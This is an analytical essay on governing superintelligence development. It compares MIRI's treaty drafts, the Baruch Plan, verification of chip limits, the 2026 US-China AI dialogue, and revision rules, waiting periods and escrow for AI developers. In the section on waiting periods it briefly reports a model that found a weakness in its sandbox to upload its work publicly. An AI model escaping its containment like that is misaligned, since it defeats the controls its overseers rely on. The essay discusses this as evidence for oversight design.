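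Under the Council's voting rule, the American and Chinese governments would both have to agree that these conditions had been met. They also have the most to gain from building superintelligence first, or jointly. Each could restrain the other, but if both wanted to go ahead, no other state could stop them.

Either could also leave, so the draft lets the Council cap annual chip production to keep any country from stockpiling chips that would help it race ahead after withdrawing.

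### A treaty without vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty sets the same computing limits as the later draft but divides power very differently.

| | Draft agreement | Treaty published with the book |
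|---|---|---|
| **Executive Council** | United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| **Changing a threshold** | Either government can veto | A majority of members present and voting, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus |
| **Exempting a project** | The Technical Body decides, and either government can veto | Two thirds of the Council |
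| **Approving a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing | Approval is automatic after 30 days unless the agency refuses or asks for more time |
| **Ordering a challenge inspection** | The Council, by consensus | The Council, by majority |

The treaty's Council could meet with ten members present, so six votes could raise the limit worldwide even if the United States and China both objected. Raising the limit would never take more than eight votes, but exempting a single project from it would take ten. This looks like a drafting oversight, since a group too small to exempt a project could instead raise the limit so that the project no longer needed an exemption.

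Automatic approval of medium-sized runs protects developers from agency delays, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous run through by missing a deadline. Under the later draft, a run could not begin until both inspectors had signed.

No single state could block a decision under the treaty, just as none could in the WEU Council, which relaxed West Germany's limits by a two-thirds vote. A stubborn government would be less of an obstacle, but the two strongest AI powers would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on a matter they regard as vital to their security.

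### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar question in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear work dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

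The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones first, and he refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the Commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

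The United States was right that a ban does little if the state that breaks it can veto the response. The Soviet Union also had reason to object, because the United States had a friendly majority in the United Nations. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have depended on the goodwill of rivals who still held the only atomic bombs. Even without vetoes, no vote could make a great power submit to punishment if it was willing to fight. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, thought the promise of certain punishment added nothing to a treaty and would probably end any chance of Soviet acceptance.

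Baruch objected to vetoes over punishment, but the case for a veto is much stronger when the decision is whether to relax a limit, because the limit stays in place while any party remains unconvinced. A veto over inspections instead protects the suspected violator. The MIRI draft requires consensus for both decisions, so its voting rules appear to let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by encouraging each government to gather its own intelligence. The book's treaty removes the veto from both decisions. It would be better to require the United States and China to agree before a threshold is raised but let a majority order an inspection, though a great power could still refuse to admit inspectors.

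A member could also use its veto over relaxation to bargain on other issues. For example, China could refuse to approve a harmless change until the United States made a concession on trade. When the Soviet Union blocked the easing of Italy's arms limits in 1951, the Western powers went ahead without it, and the members of an AI agreement might do the same if one of them used its veto too freely.

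### Who could certify a consensus

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement's signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

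Under this wording, both conditions must be met before the ban can be lifted, but meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift it, and the ban would continue by default. The statement does not specify who would decide when the conditions have been met, and neither did the biologists' letter of 1974.

A survey could measure expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those responses show no consensus on safety. A later result would be harder to interpret, since someone would have to choose the respondents and decide how many could dissent before there was no consensus. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that want to build them.

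An international panel of scientists could weigh the evidence as well as the opinions, but its members would need to be independent of both developers and governments. A referendum could settle whether the public supports lifting limits within one country, but superintelligence would affect people everywhere, including those whose governments do not hold free votes. A workable system would probably need separate bodies to assess scientific evidence and public support, because scientists have no special authority over whether the public should accept a risk.

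### Verifying the limits

The draft focuses on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them, and they are expensive and hard to make. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. The country would register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had overseen their destruction.

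The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the forbidden 10^24 in about two years. A small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold quickly but would be a slow way to cross the upper one.

Large hidden clusters are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could detect a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could also use sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblower reports.

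New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

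Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Running an existing model, which the draft allows, can look much like training a new one. But with 2025 methods, training needs far faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could leave a data centre able to run models but almost useless for training them. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to confirm the operator's account. If the Technical Body could not be sure that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off.

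Research is harder to observe than a data centre. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch for unexplained changes in their work. Inspectors would also read the code of every monitored run, and any technique missing from an approved list would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

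These checks might catch a large project, but they are much less likely to catch a few people developing a new algorithm on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI that needs little computing power could defeat the agreement. They also acknowledge that good verification can reveal a secret violation but cannot prevent an open one.

Another concession has become more serious since 2025. The draft concentrates on training and permits continued use of existing models because, according to the paper, those models did not then seem capable enough to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. If existing models can do much of that research, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which the paper describes as much harder than detecting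 a training run.

### What inspection gives away

Inspections that reassure a rival can also give it useful information. A Chinese inspector who reads an American company's training code may learn how to build a better model, and an American inspector in a Chinese military data centre may learn what the armed forces compute there. A government that meant to comply might therefore still reject inspections, and its rival could not tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

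The location of chips is also sensitive. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating them in known places partly because others could then disable them if a country broke the agreement. The register would therefore reassure countries but also give them a list of targets. One suggested technical measure would let the Council switch chips off remotely, and each side would worry that the other might find a way to use that power alone.

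To limit the exposure, the draft would let inspectors read data only under supervision, with a record of what they saw, and would bar them from taking data or storage devices away. Sensitive sites could rely more on automatic instruments and admit fewer foreign inspectors. According to the paper, such exceptions might look unfair. They would also give a government an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

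The two MIRI texts differ on who should see information about declared training runs. Under the draft agreement, the Technical Body would share it with the United States and China so that each could check it independently. The book's treaty would keep it inside the international agency unless the agency found a violation. The second method protects secrets better but requires both powers to trust the agency's judgement, which a suspicious government is unlikely to do.

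Better technology could ease the conflict. A tamper-resistant device on a chip might confirm that no large training run had taken place without revealing the code or data. The paper relies on an estimate that devices secure enough to use against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, which can be contentious even when no foreign power is involved, as OpenAI's dispute with its embedded evaluators suggests.

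### The case against an agreement

The most direct objection is that a country would give up a real advantage for a promise it could not fully check. If the United States is ahead, it would lose more from a freeze than China would. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, each government has a reason to keep developing frontier AI.

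Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, but they value that lead less than its defenders do. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a lead that short does not leave enough time to make superintelligence safe, and that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals. Someone who doubts that danger will reasonably object to giving up the lead. The argument for accepting imperfect verification depends heavily on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable.

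Chinese officials have a similar objection. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). American controls on chip exports help explain the suspicion. The draft agreement offers China something in return, because member countries would normally get permission to buy AI chips from one another. That would reverse current American policy, so it might make the agreement more attractive to China but harder for the United States to accept.

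Critics can also object to the powers the agreement would create. Governments would track researchers, suppress publications and control access to powerful computers, and an authoritarian government could use these powers against its opponents. The paper describes this risk as smaller than the risk of letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence. Its suggested protections, such as narrow powers and publicity, are sensible but would be easier to enforce in countries with independent courts.

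The evidence needed to end the ban would also be hard to produce, because researchers would have to show that their safety methods worked on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems. Exemptions for safety tests would help, but the most informative tests might need the very models that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the evidence could never be good enough, the temporary ban would become permanent. Scher and colleagues would rather have a long halt that leaders can shorten than a short one that ends too soon. That is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but it does not settle what evidence would persuade them.

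### The US-China dialogue in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments are discussing something far more modest. Their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model.

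A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

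The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two countries would then have to agree which ones to share. He expected the channel to survive or fail depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, on or shortly before 10 November, that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

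Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the press apparently reported no separate session of the dialogue. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move China opposed.

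Bessent said after the talks that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the agreement is closer to the parallel 1958 promises to suspend nuclear testing than to a treaty, and each side can interpret it for itself.

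None of these steps limits how capable an AI system either country may build. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has said he expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (aif.ru, 2026).

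## Applying West Germany's revision rule to an AI developer

An AI developer could accept limits like those West Germany accepted in 1954, with one list that nobody can relax and another that can be relaxed only with three consents. The illustration below uses invented details and error rates to test whether such a rule could work at the speed of AI development.

### Two lists and three consents

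List A contains limits that nobody can relax under the rule. It should be short, because a mistake on it would be hard to correct:

- The developer may not let a model build its successor without human involvement.
- The developer may not switch off the monitoring of models that do AI research.

Some developers might accept the ban on unsupervised successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling that practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Some legislators would put much more on the list. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A legislature could still repeal list A, just as the governments of 1954 could have signed a new treaty.

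List B contains limits that the developer can ask to relax. Without permission it may not:

- train a model above an agreed level of ability;
- use a new model for research on later models;
- release a new model;
- weaken a security measure, such as a rule that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights;
- connect models to the internet during training.

A relaxation takes four steps:

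1. The developer's board applies, naming the limit, the model and what it wants to do. It publishes a summary at least 30 days before any decision.
2. A technical body tests the model and its safeguards, and decides whether the evidence of safety is adequate.
3. A council of seven votes. Approval takes five votes.
4. The limit stays in force until both bodies have agreed. A missed deadline does not count as approval.

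This version deliberately departs from the 1954 rule by having the technical body consider only safety, leaving the benefits of a model and the progress of rivals to the council. Under the 1954 rule, NATO's commander judged whether his forces needed a weapon, so the recommendation came from someone who wanted the weapon. His closest equivalent in AI would be a large customer.

Approvals can be narrow, as many of West Germany's were. If a developer wanted its new model to help with research on the next one, the council might let 200 named researchers use it for 90 days on a monitored system. A more lenient reading of an existing limit would need the same consents as an amendment. Under that requirement, OpenAI could not have decided on its own what its rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

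### Who could test and who could decide

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | High, but there are few of them | They rely on the developer for access and sometimes for resources | They want to be invited back |
| State AI institutes | High in some fields, such as cybersecurity | Independent of the developer, but not of ministers | Their government may want to use the model |
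| Regulators | Better on procedure than on models | A statute can protect them from dismissal | They get more blame for accidents than for lost benefits |
| Rival firms | Very high | Independent of the applicant, but in competition with it | They gain from a refusal, or from going easy on one another |
| Other states | Varies widely | Independent of the developer and its government | They share the danger, and may want access or a chance to catch up |

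Rival firms know the most but are the worst choice for either role. A company that voted on a competitor's application would help decide what the competitor could sell, which could create problems under competition law. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Rivals could still submit evidence, for example that a safeguard can be bypassed in a way the applicant had missed.

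The technical body would be stronger if it combined a state AI institute with independent evaluators. The institute has legal standing and does not depend on contracts from developers, while evaluators placed inside a company can see its day-to-day work. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its own policy. The technical body should therefore test the developer against a single binding list.

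The testers also need time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks under the EU's code of practice. Among recent models in that survey, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period of access. METR received it four weeks before the release, which is about equal to the code's minimum.

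Regulators and other states are better suited to the council's role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour, in which state institutes and other third parties test a model and regulators could in time decide whether to authorise its deployment. The leading developers disagree about whether outsiders should have that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one.

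In this illustration, the council has three members from different domestic regulators, two from allied states, and two members of the public chosen by the legislature. The three domestic regulators need two other votes to approve a request, but they can block one if they all oppose it. No single official could both impose and lift a limit, as the Commerce Secretary did in June.

### How often two checks would be wrong

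Suppose the technical body approves 10 percent of unsafe requests, and the council, judging by itself, would approve 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both approve an unsafe request in 2 percent of cases (0.10 × 0.20). If the council always follows the technical body, 10 percent get through, the same as with no council. If it follows the technical body half the time and judges for itself otherwise, 6 percent get through.

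The second check also blocks more safe requests. Suppose the technical body refuses 15 percent of safe requests and the council independently refuses 10 percent. Both would approve only 76.5 percent of them (0.85 × 0.90), so 23.5 percent would be refused.

| | Technical body alone | Both, judging independently | Council always follows the technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 10% | 2% | 10% |
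| Safe requests refused | 15% | 23.5% | 15% |

If 80 of 100 requests are safe and 20 are unsafe, an independent council reduces the unsafe approvals from 2 to 0.4 on average and raises the mistaken refusals from 12 to 18.8. That is about four extra refusals for each unsafe approval prevented, so the council is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken refusal. It surely does for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not for a small change to a data centre's security. The council could leave minor requests to the technical body, much as the NIH left many DNA experiments to local committees.

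Repeated applications would weaken the protection. If a refused developer could reapply without restriction, and each attempt had the same 2 percent chance of approval, an unsafe request would have a 9.6 percent chance of being approved within five attempts. That is nearly as bad as a council that follows the technical body. A refused developer should therefore need new evidence or better safeguards before it reapplies.

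Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy, because both bodies would read much of the same evidence, most of it from the developer. The WEU Council may have approved requests because they were sensible or because it deferred to NATO's commander. An AI council would do better with its own advisers, a written dissent from any tester who disagreed, and an expert paid to argue against each application.

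### What a yearly review would miss

Anthropic proposed in June that a federal law's criteria for which developers it covers be reviewed at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The law would start with limits on computing power and eventually move to measures of capability.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If a council set its limits when the best model could complete 16-hour tasks and met again a year later, the best model would by then be able to complete 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks.

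METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 figures showed this length doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would mean a 17-fold increase in a year. Later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months. All these estimates are uncertain for the newest models, because METR considers its current tasks too short to measure reliably beyond 16 hours. Danger, such as the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, also doesn't rise in proportion to task length.

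A yearly review would do the most damage where a limit needs tightening. A cap on computing power, for example, needs tightening whenever algorithms improve. In the illustration, the council would review its definitions every four months and whenever a new model passed a set level on the technical body's tests. It could tighten a limit with four votes but would still need five to relax one. Narrowing a definition would count as relaxing a limit, because a developer could otherwise redefine "research on later models" to exclude most of its research.

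The developer could apply without waiting for these reviews. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about institutions that move too slowly. He compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The procedure could be shortened to about six weeks if the 20 business days of testing ran alongside the 30 days of public notice and the council voted within the following two weeks. At one doubling every four months, task length grows by about 27 percent in that time. A missed deadline would delay a useful model without letting an unsafe one through. Developers could also apply while a model was still in training, using results from partly trained versions.

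### Rivals, relocation and capture

A developer under this rule might lose ground to rivals not bound by it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic had put off training its next model. Amodei said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. A decision that took six weeks would use up 12 to 23 percent of such a lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. Several decisions in a row could use up all of it, so the developer should be able to combine related requests.

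A law that covered every large domestic developer would remove most of the disadvantage at home. Where the rivals are foreign, the council would have to weigh the danger of falling behind against the danger of the model, and give its reasons. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that a stop controlled by the company becomes negotiable just when competition makes stopping harmful to it. That is a good reason to take the decision away from the company, but domestic regulators would feel the same pressure. The allied and public members are on the council partly to resist it.

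Work can also move beyond the reach of the limits, as West Germany's plans for a bomb with France and Italy showed. A developer could train a restricted model through a foreign subsidiary, a partner or a rented data centre. The limits in the illustration therefore apply to the developer and anyone using its weights, money or staff, wherever they work. They would not stop engineers who resigned and started again abroad, though those engineers would still need to obtain chips.

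If limits cover only release, a developer can also easily move work outside them by keeping a model private and using it inside the company. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse an internal model, that the model could act against their intentions, and that even storing its weights creates a risk of theft.

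AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that delaying release alone may make matters worse. A company could use its private model to build a stronger one while the public, other researchers and most officials knew only about the older generation. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying release unless developers also slow development and internal use. Its author accepts that early release helps criminals and rival developers as well as defenders, and is far from sure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Still, the argument seems strong enough to keep internal research on list B alongside release.

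The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, voiced a fear many critics of regulation already had, that the regulator is the weakest point in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that the plan does nothing to align the officials who could stop AI, and that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents shut others out. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would spare most small firms the paperwork, but they would also give a few very large companies strong reason to court the same few officials.

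Several members with different employers are harder to win over than one. Fixed terms, published votes and a ban on taking jobs with developers for some years afterwards would also help. These measures would not make the body competent. The AI Monitor concedes that outside overseers may not yet know enough to hold the power to stop work, and that weak oversight can produce only the appearance of safety. Under this rule, the technical body would have to refuse any application it could not assess. An independent but incompetent body would therefore block a good deal of harmless work, and pressure to replace it with a lenient one would grow.

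### Whether a board can bind its successors

A developer's future directors may not want the rule, even if its current directors do. A board can normally repeal a policy that an earlier board adopted, and courts are suspicious of attempts to prevent this. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, struck down a provision that would have made a newly elected board wait six months before dropping a takeover defence.

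The company itself can still be bound in ways that outlast its directors. It can sign a contract with an outside body, though a later board might break the contract and pay damages. It can put the consent requirement in its charter, which normally can't be changed without votes of both the board and the shareholders, but shareholders who wanted faster growth might approve the change. A statute is the firmest basis because neither the board nor the shareholders can repeal it. It also avoids the argument over whether directors have given up their duty to use their own judgement.

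### Fixed waiting periods

A much simpler rule would make every developer wait a set time before using a new model in certain ways. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling its delays "costly".

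The wait matters more as research speeds up. If a new model needs four months to help produce the next one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from four months to about seven. If automation cut those four months to one, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, each built with the help of the last. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. The developer could still make each generation a bigger step, or do much of the work with older models.

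Under a waiting period, nobody has to weigh evidence or win a vote, so a company has less to manipulate. But somebody must check the dates and decide which work the wait covers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify Anthropic's wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities research, which must wait, and what counts as safety work, which is exempt. Research on how to control a model can easily make it more useful too.

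An independent auditor could take over that job and also handle emergencies. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software and only the new model could find it quickly, the auditor might let the developer use the model for that task at once. A sensible exception would last a week, exclude any research on later models, and appear in a public report. An auditor paid by the developer would be tempted to declare emergencies too readily, so the council should appoint and pay the auditor.

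The waiting period also has to produce some evidence. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could upload its work to a public website. Earlier models had given up. Failures like this may appear only when a model works for a long time, so barring all internal use during the waiting period could prevent staff from discovering them. Closely monitored trials would be better, with the model barred from wider research until they finished.

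A fixed wait ends on schedule even if the trials go badly. Freedom Bunker notes that a qualified agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposal. That gives an outsider power over the decision, but the restriction lapses unless the agency acts, which is the reverse of West Germany's default. A short wait for every model would work well alongside a requirement for the council's consent to the most dangerous uses.

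### Expiry dates and the Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, many of them with expiry dates, and the United Nations lifted sanctions. The deal also had an unusual rule, known as snapback, for restoring the sanctions. If a participating state complained to the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

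Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and a veto would help restore the sanctions. Russia or China therefore could not protect Iran by blocking a vote, whereas the Soviet Union had once blocked changes to Italy's peace treaty.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire on 18 October. The Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China denied that this was valid. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most Council members denied that it still had the right to do so. A rule can prevent a veto from blocking reimposition without ensuring that the states that opposed reimposition will enforce it.

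For AI, it would be better to keep the limit permanent and put the expiry date on the relaxation. The council might approve internal use of a model for six months, after which the developer would have to apply again. If two members complained before then that a safeguard had failed, permission would end 30 days later unless five members voted to keep it. Requiring two complainants would make it harder for one state to interrupt a competitor's work for commercial reasons. The technical body would need the power to suspend use immediately if the danger were urgent, because 30 days is too long to leave an unsafe model running.

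Expiry dates on the limits themselves would be much riskier. The Iran deal's dates were set 10 years or more ahead, and nobody can sensibly predict AI over such a period. Doubling every four months for 10 years would mean an increase of about a billion times, which mostly shows that the trend is of little use for predictions that far ahead.

Reimposing a limit also cannot undo all the effects of relaxing it. A developer can stop using a model, but its engineers will remember what they learned, and copies of published weights will remain in circulation. Temporary permission therefore suits internal use and access through the developer's own servers. Publishing the weights should require the fullest review because the council could not reverse it.

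### Escrow and other commitment devices

A developer might also back its promise with something it would lose by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. Escrow could also be used to hold a company to a capability restriction.

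Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by using a restricted model early, with a 50% chance that somebody would find out. To deter this, the expected loss must exceed the gain, so the deposit must be more than $4 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.5). If the model became more valuable and the gain rose to $20 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty for governments, since an amount that looks huge today may be trivial to whoever has powerful AI. The problem is worse for public promises, because the only penalty for breaking them is a damaged reputation.

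Setting a repayment date also creates a problem, because a company that gets its money back after three years can wait until then and break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can go on using, such as AI chips housed in another country and operated remotely. A developer could train its models in a data centre run by an independent custodian, who would cut off the chips if the company broke a limit. The deposit could last indefinitely, because the company would have full use of the chips for as long as it complied.

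States might seize their property back by force. A company is less likely to, but it could copy its weights to other computers before the custodian acted, so the custodian would have to control the copies too. Patell and Guest stress that later leaders may have different aims. Unlike a promise by the present managers, escrow would give a new chief executive who didn't care about the old commitment a reason to keep it, because breaking it would mean losing the deposit.

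Someone also has to decide whether the company has broken its promise. A large deposit would give the company a strong reason to wait for the consent of the technical body and the council if they made that decision, but would add little to an ordinary promise if the company could decide for itself.
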